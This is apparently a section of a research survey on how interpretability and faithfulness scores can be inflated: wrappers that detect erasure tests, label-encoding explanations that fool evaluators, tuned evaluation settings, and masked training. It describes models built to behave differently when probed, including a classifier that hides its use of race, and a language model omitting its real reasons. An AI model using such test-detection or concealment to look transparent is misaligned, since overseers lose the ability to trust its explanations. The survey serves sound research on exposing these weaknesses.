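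Lei You proves that the size of a model's reaction alone can't show what kind of reaction it is. The DECAF method takes two versions of an image, such as the same object on two backgrounds, and reveals both gradually while comparing the model's outputs. A difference partway through counts as evidence if it points the same way as the final difference, and as contradiction if it points the other way. If the final difference is negligible, the earlier difference counts as fragility. When the three kinds are equally common and equally large, a rule that uses only size identifies the right kind at most a third of the time.

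In an audit of 72 image classifiers, revealing the images region by region instead of fading them in raised the total reaction by nearly 80%, even though the models and the finished images were the same. Evidence hardly changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Rankings of the models by total reaction also differed greatly between the two methods, with correlations of only 0.17 and 0.26. The audit shows how much a total can depend on the perturbation, but fragility is not identical to the error defined above, because DECAF does not determine why a model reacts.

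### Limits that differ between models

Models A and B have the same target, but most published comparisons involve models that make different decisions or reach them differently. Even a perfect explanation can then score higher for one model than for another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), for which researchers remove inputs one at a time and average the drop in the model's output over all the steps. When they remove the most important inputs first, AOPC is a version of comprehensiveness.

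Two of their toy models are weighted sums of four inputs, each either on or off. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. With every input on, both models output 1, and the weights are the correct explanation. Removing inputs one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.9. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs.

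Two other toy models combine their inputs in pairs. Trying every possible order of removal gives each model's limits:

| Toy model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, spread over many inputs | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum, mostly one input | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either input of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both inputs of a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

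The worst possible explanation of the last model scores higher than the best possible explanation of the one above it. The highest possible score also differs between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the model's own limits for that input:

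$$\text{normalized AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

Checking every order is feasible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search to find the limits for longer ones. Normalizing often changed which models ranked as most faithful. On one set of news articles, the correlation between models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalizing was only 0.25. Rankings of attribution methods within a single model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalized scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues that proposed masked training. They say conclusions based on such comparisons may need re-evaluation.

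Normalization removes differences of scale. If training doubled every drop in a model's output, regardless of which words were missing, the score and both limits would double and the normalized score would stay the same. It would also stay the same if training added a constant to every drop. But normalization can't correct a selective change, because the limits come from the model's responses to the same kind of masked text. If a model learns to react strongly when the highlighted words are masked and weakly when others are, its score moves closer to its upper limit.

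Large gaps between models also remain after normalization. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for one classifier trained on film reviews and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second classifier fits the methods' assumptions less well, for example because it combines words in more complicated ways. The gap could also arise if the two classifiers respond differently to the mask symbol.

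### What it takes to call a score inflated

The average over whole reviews is only one possible target. Covert and colleagues point out that it can credit an input the model's calculation never uses. In the loan example, taxes reveal income, so they would count as informative even for the first formula, which ignores them. Covert and colleagues suggest other ways of removing inputs when the goal is to understand the mechanism rather than the information in the data.

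Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this kind of choice is unavoidable. Two faithfulness tests might disagree, they say, because people hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because they share an idea but make it precise in different ways, or because they agree on an exact quantity but measure it with different errors. After rewriting eight tests for attributions and highlights in a common form, they conclude that the second reason explains most of the differences. An explanation has to be accurate, but a highlight could mean either that the verdict depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough to produce it.

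In one constructed example, a model has four inputs, and three explanations of the same output each highlight two of them. The first explanation exactly predicts how much the output falls when any single input is removed, so it ranks best on a test of those predictions. It ranks worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and those two metrics rank the other two explanations in opposite orders. Every score is exact, so the conflicting rankings are not a sign of inflation.

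Shanklin and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. The right reasons to list therefore depend on whether the notice should divide up responsibility or help the applicant find the most useful correction.

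Whether a score is inflated therefore depends on what it is taken to show. If B's highlight is taken to mean only that confidence will fall by 0.7 when these words are removed, that is true and the score is exact. If it is taken to mean that the classifier relies on these words to that extent when classifying whole reviews, the same score may be far too high. Transparency concerns the second interpretation. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement for a missing input is part of the definition or the measurement, and the dispute over masked training is largely about that choice.

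Researchers can compare Models A and B without agreeing on exactly what quantity the comprehensiveness score should measure, as long as that quantity depends only on how the models behave on whole reviews. Any such quantity is the same for both models, but their scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so at least one score must be wrong. Researchers need evidence other than the scores to find out which.

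## Experiments that raise scores on purpose

Researchers can be sure that a high interpretability score doesn't reflect transparency if they built the model to produce that score. Hsia and colleagues did this in 2024 with real text classifiers, and others have since used similar methods to inflate other scores.

### A wrapper that recognizes the test

Hsia and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, as a classifier on five datasets from the ERASER benchmark: film reviews, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MultiRC (reading comprehension across several sentences), FEVER (checking factual claims) and Evidence Inference (working out from clinical trial reports which treatments work). In each text, they highlighted the 10% of words with the highest attributions, using LIME, attention and integrated gradients. As a baseline, they also highlighted words at random.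 Attention uses the weights that the network gives to words as it combines them. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from a blank to the real text.

They then trained another BERT model as a detector to classify the kind of text it receives. For film reviews, there are five kinds: a whole review, the highlight from a positive or a negative review, and the leftover words from a positive or a negative review. Training examples are very easy to make, because every review in the training set provides a highlight and leftovers of a known kind.

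A wrapper combines the two models. When the detector reports a whole review, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output. When the detector reports the highlight from a positive review, the wrapper sets the confidence in "positive" to 1, and when the detector reports the leftovers, the wrapper sets that confidence to 0. With a perfect detector, both scores would reach their limits and add up to 1.

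These are the results for film reviews, without and with the wrapper:

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

The F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, stayed at 92.4 throughout. On average, comprehensiveness improved by 0.59 and sufficiency by 0.05. On BoolQ the gains were 0.63 and 0.20, and LIME's sum reached 1.00, but the BoolQ classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 58.4.

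With the wrapper, random highlights scored more than twice as high as LIME's did without it. The exact numbers for random highlights need caution, because Hsia and colleagues print identical ones for film reviews and BoolQ. They also report average confidences for film reviews of 64.8% on the random highlight and 94.8% on the leftovers, which imply a sum without the wrapper of −0.30 rather than −0.05. One of the two rows was probably copied by mistake. On MultiRC, the wrapper raised the sum for random highlights from −0.29 to 0.47, again higher than the best method without the wrapper, which scored 0.11.

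The detectors for film reviews were right 85% to 94% of the time, which is why the sums fall short of 1. Across all datasets they recognized 99% of whole texts, so the wrapper rarely changed a real prediction. On MultiRC and FEVER, F1 fell by up to 1.5 points.

The wrapper preserves the highlights only if they are computed from the original classifier. This makes no difference for attention, which needs only one run on the whole review. But LIME runs the classifier on copies of the review with words removed, so rerunning it on the wrapped classifier might trigger the detector and produce a different highlight.

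The experiment provides one working example, which is enough to prove that a high score is not sufficient evidence of a faithful explanation. It does not measure how often ordinary training has the same effect. The detector learned from the same kinds of highlights and leftovers that the test uses, labeled by verdict, and a handwritten rule then set the confidence. Ordinary training includes neither step. Hsia and colleagues also acknowledge that a detector might fail if an attribution method produced altered texts that looked natural.

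They conclude that the two scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. A benchmark is meant to encourage people to optimize it, they argue, so optimizing it should bring real progress, as lowering error rates on the ImageNet photo collection did for computer vision. This is a good argument against using the scores for a public leaderboard, but it is weaker when a researcher compares two highlighting methods on one classifier that nobody has optimized for the scores.

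### An evaluator trained on masked text

The wrapper works because erasure tests query the classifier itself on altered text. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had already proposed a score called EVAL-X that queries a separate evaluator model instead. The evaluator is trained to predict the correct labels of reviews with random words masked, so texts with gaps resemble its training data. An explanation scores well if the evaluator can classify the review from the highlighted words alone.

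EVAL-X checks classifiers that first select some words from a review and then classify the review from those words only. If the selector and the classifier train together, the selector may come to encode the label in its selection, for instance by selecting a period from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The classifier would still be accurate, but EVAL-X's evaluator could infer little from a period or a comma, and its low accuracy would expose the encoding.

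Hsia and colleagues devised two codes that EVAL-X often fails to detect. Both use the classifier's prediction but no information about how the classifier produced it.

The word-frequency code highlights the words in a review that are most typical of training reviews whose label matches the verdict. Hsia and colleagues counted the code as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was at least ten points below the classifier's 92.5%. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one highlighted word and 77.6% with five, so EVAL-X caught those versions. With more words its accuracy was too high for detection, at 83.7% with ten, 91.7% with 50 and 92.4% with 100. The ten-word figure is an average over five evaluators that varied by about five points, so some of them would have caught the code.

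The other code picks words by querying the evaluator. Someone with access to the evaluator can search each review for a single word that makes it output the desired label, and the evaluator's accuracy would then match the classifier's exactly. To simulate someone without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four substitute evaluators and combined their votes. The real evaluator's accuracy was 80.0% with ten words, low enough to count as detection, but rose to 83.0% with 50 and 91.0% with 100.

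The word-frequency code highlights words that do suggest a label, as "superb" suggests a positive review. EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words predict the label, so its score can't show whether the classifier relied on them.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, responded to this attack. Ranganath had also helped design EVAL-X. By their definition, an explanation encodes the label if the choice of words carries information about it that the words themselves do not. Write $y$ for the label, $x_v$ for the words at a set of positions $v$, and $E_v = 1$ for the event that the method highlights exactly those positions. An explanation encodes if, for some highlights that actually occur,

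$$q(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v)$$

Their example has three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ lands heads, the label copies $a$, and if $c$ lands tails, it copies $b$, with a 10% chance of error either way. Suppose an explanation can show only one coin, and shows whichever one the label copies. When an evaluator trained on random masks sees only $a$, it gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if the label copies $a$) and 0.5 (if it copies $b$). But the label actually matches 90% of the time, because the explanation shows $a$ only when $c$ lands heads, so the choice of coin reveals $c$ without showing it.

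Puli and colleagues score explanations by the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label, so higher is better. They prove that the best explanation under this score never encodes. In the example, that explanation shows $c$ and the coin that $c$ selects, and it scores −0.33, compared with −0.44 for the one-coin code. If explanations can show only one coin, however, the code scores best, because an explanation that always shows the same coin scores at most −0.61.

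This only partly answers Hsia and colleagues, who measured the evaluator's accuracy and how well it ranked reviews, rather than log probabilities. In the coin example, the code ties with the best explanation on both measures.

Puli and colleagues' remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information added by the choice of which parts of the input an explanation shows. They tested it on composite images in which a color determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. Under EVAL-X, an explanation that showed the relevant picture but hid the color scored −0.41, while one that always showed the same picture scored lower, at −0.61. STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring the first −0.87 and the second −0.61. Estimating the penalty requires training more models, and their errors can lower the score of an explanation that does not encode.

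Encoding also occurs without anyone designing it. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The researchers told the model to list every word it had used to judge the film. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

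### Changing the test instead of the model

Evaluators can also change a result without changing the model or its explanations. Their choices in an erasure test on images include what replaces the removed pixels, how many pixels to remove at each step and whether to normalize the attributions first. Published studies combine these choices in many ways, and nobody can show which combination is correct without known correct explanations to compare against.

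Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on image classifiers. Saliency uses gradients, Kernel SHAP is a version of SHAP, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They removed the most important pixels first, plotted the model's output after each step, and used the area under the curve as the score, so lower is better. For handwritten digits, changing only what replaced the pixels moved LRP from last place to first:

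| Method | Random noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The researchers tested 18 combinations of three replacements, three step sizes and the choice of whether to normalize, looking for the one that most favored a given method. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first. On ImageNet, saliency came first whichever method they tried to favor, although they could almost eliminate its lead over Kernel SHAP.

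Choosing the best settings for one method at a time changed the scores more. For example, LRP's score on digits dropped from 25.20 to 7.86. Much of the change probably comes from how the score is calculated. Judging by the sizes of the scores, the area seems to grow with the number of steps, in which case removing twice as many pixels per step would roughly halve any explanation's score. The changes in ranking are better evidence of manipulation, because all three methods are scored with the same settings.

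To limit such manipulation, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to decide which settings to include. Averaging also wouldn't expose a wrapped classifier whose detector had learned to recognize every replacement on the list. Choosing settings to suit the explanation's purpose, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, would leave evaluators less freedom to choose them based on the results.

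Manipulated settings are easier to detect than a manipulated model. If a paper reports its settings, a reader with access to the model can try others, but the way a model has learned to react to masked inputs may persist whatever the settings.

### Newer scores and newer shortcuts

The wrapper would not affect a score that never sends the model an altered input. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a score, called AXE, for models that classify rows of a table. Suppose that, according to an explanation, income was the most important factor in a loan decision. AXE finds the real applicants with the most similar incomes, takes the majority of the model's decisions about them, and checks whether that majority matches the decision being explained.

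Rawal and colleagues tested AXE with an attack on LIME and SHAP that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. The attacked models base their predictions about real people on a protected attribute, such as race, but switch to an irrelevant column when an input looks artificial. A good score should be higher for the explanation that identifies the protected attribute. AXE was higher for that explanation in all ten models tested, while a score resembling comprehensiveness failed in three and a score resembling sufficiency failed in seven.

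AXE still has the weakness that Hsia and colleagues found in EVAL-X, because it rewards columns that predict the decision whether or not the model uses them. For each applicant, an explanation method could highlight a column on which most of the closest applicants received the same decision. This would work like the evaluator-query code, with a vote among applicants replacing the evaluator.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examines a test of the explanations that language models write for their own answers. The test inserts a word into the question, and if the answer changes, the explanation should mention that word. Siegel and colleagues call a score $\alpha$-gameable if a model can reach $\alpha$ even when its mentions are statistically independent of which words matter. The score on this simple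 test is 1-gameable, because a model can pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation, which doesn't show which words mattered.

They also examined a version that measures the correlation between mentioning a word and the word's effect on the answer. This version is at most 0-gameable, because an explanation that repeats everything mentions words that don't affect the answer as often as words that do. The guarantee covers only explanations that carry no information about which words matter, so it doesn't limit how far training on the score could raise it by other means.

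Language models are now also used to interpret sparse autoencoders, which break another model's activations down into many "features", ideally one per concept. One language model describes each feature, and another scores the description by checking it against examples. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that optimizing such scores favors generic descriptions that fit many features at once. It found a collision rate of 82.1% among descriptions written by human experts, and predicts that automated descriptions are no better, but does not test this.

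In a common test, a scorer reads a description of a feature and a snippet of text with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a rule that only counts the marks can score higher than language models that read the descriptions. In stored tests of features from GPT-2, an older language model, snippets that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and snippets that did not had 3.6. A counting rule that was given the number of marks in non-activating snippets scored 0.969, where 0.5 is chance, while the language models scored 0.838. A counting rule that was not given that number still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844, but a small sample from a newer model, Gemma, was inconclusive.

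Chen recommends publishing each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the description. The scorers don't seem to have used the shortcut. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the score of the one scorer retested didn't change, and neither did the gap in the only published comparison Chen could recompute.

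## Experiments that train models on masked inputs

Hsia and colleagues changed how a classifier responds to altered text to show that an interpretability score can rise without the model becoming more transparent. Other researchers make a similar change by training models on masked inputs, because they want an erasure test to measure something the model has learned rather than how it happens to extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs.

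### Retraining, and training once

Hooker and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in 2019. The tester computes attributions for an ordinary image classifier, masks the highest-scoring pixels in every image, trains a new classifier on the masked images and measures its accuracy. The tester then repeats this with more pixels masked. Because each new classifier is trained on masked images, a fall in accuracy should be due to the loss of useful pixels rather than to the masked images being unfamiliar.

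But the attributions describe the original classifier, not the retrained ones. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) object that retraining measures how much information is left in the data, which can differ from what the original model relied on. Suppose a film-review classifier relies on "great" and ignores "like". A correct highlight marks "great", but a classifier retrained without that word can learn to use "like" instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct highlight looks wrong.

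*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) adds that repeated retraining takes a lot of compute and leaks the correct label to the new model through the pattern of masked words. A recursive version of ROAR recomputes the attributions after each round of masking. This handles redundant words such as "like", but it still takes a lot of compute and leaks the label.

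In the masked training that Hase and colleagues proposed in 2021, one model learns from randomly masked texts, and researchers then explain and test that same model without retraining it. Saliency guided training, which Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi introduced the same year, is even closer to an erasure test. During training, it hides the inputs with the smallest gradients and penalizes the model if its output changes, so the training objective closely resembles sufficiency.

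### Masked images

Brocki and Chung's own method, feature perturbation augmentation, trains an image classifier once. In about half of the training batches it blanks random pixels and small random squares, without consulting any attribution method. To score an attribution, Brocki and Chung blank a test image's pixels from most to least important, then do the same in reverse order, and measure the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better. These are the scores for a classifier of food photographs:

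| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Training with blanked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, unsigned | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Signed attributions separate pixels that count for the predicted class from pixels that count against it, while unsigned ones give only the strength of each pixel's effect. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Its squared version, which is unsigned, had the highest score after ordinary training but scored less than half as high as the signed methods after training with blanked pixels. The best-scoring attribution method can therefore depend on how the model was trained. Training with blanked pixels also lowered accuracy on whole photographs from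 83.5% to 81.5%.

The study's best evidence for repair comes from pixels with negative scores. When Brocki and Chung blanked those pixels first, the output of the classifier trained with blanked pixels rose before it fell, as it should if those pixels counted against the class. The ordinary classifier's output fell at once, and Brocki and Chung suggest that the disturbance from blank pixels had hidden the rise. The training masks were random, so the classifier could not have learned which pixels an attribution method would pick.

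Anders and colleagues showed that a classifier's accuracy on real photographs leaves much of its gradients undetermined. This limits the evidence, because gradients can agree with the effects of blanking pixels without showing what decides the class of an ordinary photograph.

Brocki and Chung also tried an existing technique that erases random rectangles during training. It kept accuracy at 83.5%, but the output still fell as soon as they blanked pixels with negative scores. The improvement therefore came from training on perturbations much like those in the test, not from general familiarity with missing parts. This result is consistent with repair, since each kind of artifact needs its own correction, but it is also consistent with coaching.

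Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained models on perturbations copied from the metrics themselves. They wanted to know whether different images would then agree about which attribution methods are best. To measure this, they borrowed Krippendorff's alpha from psychometrics, treating each image as a judge that ranks 12 attribution methods:

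$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the images agree no more than they would by chance.

Gomez and Mouchère found that adding perturbed images to the training raised alpha by an average of 0.06 across five datasets and eight metrics. The average gain was 0.09 for explanation methods that perturb the image and close to zero for gradient-based methods. Individual results varied widely. When the training also used a loss that discourages overconfidence, alpha on car photographs rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another.

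Higher agreement makes a benchmark more reliable, but it does not show that the ranking is right. Gomez and Mouchère placed their masks using a rough map of the model's own activations. Covert and colleagues' proof assumes masks that don't depend on the input, so it does not apply here, which makes these masks a weaker basis for repair than Brocki and Chung's.

On a dataset of bird photographs, training on perturbed images raised accuracy on such images from 44.1% to 57.2%, while accuracy on whole images fell from 76.6% to 74.1%. A small amount of this training may be enough. In a separate experiment on car photographs, Gomez and Mouchère gave perturbed images only a twentieth of the total weight in training, and alpha was already close to its final value for three metrics based on blurring.

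### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict words hidden behind a mask symbol. Developers usually train such models with only 12% or 15% of the words hidden, but an erasure test may hide all of them. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a task such as sentiment classification. Fine-tuning normally uses texts with no words hidden, so the model may lose its ability to handle the symbol.

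Masked fine-tuning leaves half of the texts in each batch whole. For each of the others, it picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and hides each word with that probability. All texts keep their correct labels, so the model learns to classify both whole and masked texts. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on whole texts, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the training data. Training on masked texts alone did reduce performance on whole texts.

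Madsen and colleagues next checked whether the masked texts in the erasure test were still out of distribution. Attribution methods choose words deliberately, so their masks might look unlike the random ones from training. The check used MaSF, a statistical test originally developed for images. MaSF records the range of values that each internal activation takes on a set of reference texts, then calculates how extreme the activations are for a new text. It combines these results into a single p-value, and a value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the text is out of distribution. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently.

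Madsen and colleagues masked the reference texts in the same way as the training texts, so passing this test shows that masks chosen by an attribution method produce activations similar to those from random masks. It doesn't show that the model processes masked reviews as it processes whole ones. They also note that no such test can prove that a text is in distribution, because a pass is only a lack of evidence against it.

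The last step is the erasure test. The tester hides the 10% of words with the highest attributions, recomputes the attributions for the remaining text, and repeats this until every word is hidden. At each stage, the tester compares the model's performance with its performance after random masking. The score is the area between the two performance curves, as a percentage of the area for an explanation that immediately reduces performance to the level of a fully masked text. Subtracting the random curve corrects for any extra sensitivity to masks that doesn't depend on which words are hidden, but not for a sensitivity to particular words that the model learned only for masked texts.

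Madsen and colleagues compared their scores with published results from recursive ROAR. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2 contains short artificial stories with questions.

| Dataset | Unsigned attribution method | Recursive ROAR | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Gradient | 26.1 | 40.4 |
| SST2 | Input times gradient | 18.6 | 23.5 |
| SST2 | Integrated gradients | 32.9 | 45.3 |
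| bAbI-2 | Gradient | 57.8 | 96.3 |
| bAbI-2 | Input times gradient | 48.1 | 92.0 |
| bAbI-2 | Integrated gradients | 42.0 | 98.3 |

They conclude that explanations of their models are more faithful, but warn that the comparison is imperfect. The two columns come from different models, and ROAR leaks the correct label. The higher scores could mean that the new models are easier to explain or that ROAR's scores were too low. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients moved from last place to first, although its lead over the plain gradient is within the margin of error.

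Two other methods scored even higher on SST2. Leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and records the change in output, scored 171 in its signed form, and a search for the most damaging masking order scored 187. Scores can exceed 100 because hiding the words that support the correct label can push the model toward the wrong one. Madsen and colleagues see the search as a benefit of their approach, since the test takes little compute and they can therefore search directly for the most faithful explanation. But the explanation and the test then perform almost the same operation on the same model, so a high score is unsurprising even if masked texts don't reveal how the model treats whole ones.

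Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but they did not score the same explanations on models with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the score invalid there. They acknowledge that this comparison, the most important one, is missing. Their reasoning is consistent, but if the score is meaningless for ordinary models, nobody can use it to show that the explanations improved. Showing that would require a test that is valid for both kinds of model.

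Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, present models of this kind as a promising direction but warn against trusting them too easily. They argue that researchers took the faithfulness of earlier kinds of explanation for granted and could do so again. New arguments for faithfulness are especially hard to judge because nobody has had time to find their flaws.

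### Masking from the start of training

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, is trained on masked text from the start. It is a diffusion model, which learns to restore text in which a mask symbol replaces a random share of the words. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that the symbol therefore has a learned meaning, "no information at this position", that it lacks in ordinary language models.

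This training is meant to satisfy the paper's validity condition, which makes an attribution faithful if its predictions also agree with the actual effects of interventions. A model counts as inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of attribution, if it meets three conditions beyond validity and agreement:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
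- **Interpretation:** the descriptions that people read match what the variables encode.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Agreement has a numerical form. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the actual change in the model's score for an output word $y$, $\hat\Delta \ell_y$ is the change that the explanation predicts, and $\xi$ is a tolerance chosen in advance, then

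$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$$

This standard is demanding because an explanation must get the size of an effect right as well as rank the inputs correctly. The guarantee covers only specified queries, such as what happens when a certain word is masked.

Steerling-8B also explains its outputs through concepts. Just before it chooses a word, the model splits its internal state into three parts:

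$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. The second, $\hat u$, comes from a larger set of unlabeled concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The three parts' contributions to an output word's score add up exactly, so agreement holds by construction for changes made at this point in the network.

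Guide Labs measures the result with four metrics. Concept loss measures errors in detecting labeled concepts, and independence loss measures how much the labeled and unlabeled parts overlap. Concept contribution is the share of the prediction that comes from concepts of either kind. For concept alignment, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the words that a concept promotes match its label. All four improved with computing power in smaller models. Guide Labs fitted two kinds of curve to those results, one using total computing power and the other using model size and the amount of training text, and compared their predictions with Steerling-8B:

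| Metric | Better direction | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs emphasizes that independence loss was better than predicted from computing power. However, it was much worse than predicted by the curve based on model size and training text, even though that curve fitted the smaller models more closely. The general trend is encouraging, but Guide Labs was scoring its own product on metrics it designed alongside that product.

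Training also targets most of these metrics directly. Concept loss and independence loss are part of the training objective, and another part pushes the remainder $\varepsilon$ toward zero, which raises concept contribution. Guide Labs could have raised concept contribution to its maximum of 1 by removing the remainder, but decided against it because the model became less capable. A value of 1 would not mean that people could understand the prediction, since unlabeled concepts count toward concept contribution. Concept alignment is the most informative of the four metrics because no part of the objective rewards it directly.

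None of the four metrics tests whether masking a word has the effect that an input attribution predicts. Steerling-8B's input attributions use integrated gradients, starting from the mask symbol and moving in small steps toward the real word. The intermediate steps blend the two, but in training the model saw only the mask symbol or a real word at each position. Their validity is therefore in doubt by the paper's own definition, although Guide Labs describes the path as going through states that the model saw in training.

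A steering experiment shows how the validity condition works in practice. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the model's internal state and checked whether the generated text expressed that concept. On a version of the model from late in the first phase of training, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but text quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength.

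Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered such an addition during training. To fix it, Guide Labs trained the model further, adding concept directions and rewarding the model for activating the corresponding concepts and producing related words. This may give users better control, but it makes success on the same steering test weaker evidence about the role concepts play in unsteered text. The model would now respond to an added direction because training rewarded that response, regardless of the concept's role without steering.

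Masking can also change a model's ordinary abilities. Over the first phase of training, Guide Labs raised the typical share of hidden words to 80%, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell in the second half of that phase. In a later trial, further training with heavy masking left the MMLU score at 0.280, while training with masking rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% raised it to 0.416. A change in an interpretability score after masked training may therefore partly reflect a change in how the model handles whole texts.

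### Repair or coaching

The argument for repair is strongest for texts with every word hidden, because this is a rare case in which researchers know how a model should respond to a masked input. Such a text reveals only its length, so a sensible classifier should do about as well as one that always guesses the most common label. The RoBERTa models did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning but matched it after masked fine-tuning.

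Texts with only a few gaps also support repair. Under masked fine-tuning, about a tenth of the masked texts have less than 10% of their words hidden, so they are nearly whole reviews. If the model used entirely different rules for these texts than for whole reviews, it would have to learn two ways of classifying almost identical texts. One shared set of rules seems simpler, although training won't necessarily find it.

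Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's own explanation of why their method works gives the best reason for doubt. They compare it to learning two tasks at once and argue that language models have enough spare capacity to do both. But a model could also use that capacity to learn separate rules for masked inputs. Training rewards correct labels in both halves of the batch, whether or not the model reaches them in the same way.

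Suppose many reviews end with a rating such as "8/10", and a classifier relies on the rating alone whenever there is one. Masking during training often hides the rating, so the classifier learns to use words such as "great" and "dull" when the rating is missing. When an erasure test then hides "8/10", the classifier uses "great" instead, and its confidence hardly changes. The test therefore gives the rating a low score, even though the rating decides the label of every unmasked review that contains one.

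The classifier's response to the masked review may still be reasonable. A review full of praise probably had a high rating, so high confidence is correct if the target is the average over whole reviews that fit the remaining words. But a reader who wants to know what the classifier uses on whole reviews would draw the wrong conclusion from that confidence. Masked training can therefore correct a measurement of the information in the remaining words without making the classifier's ordinary decisions more transparent.

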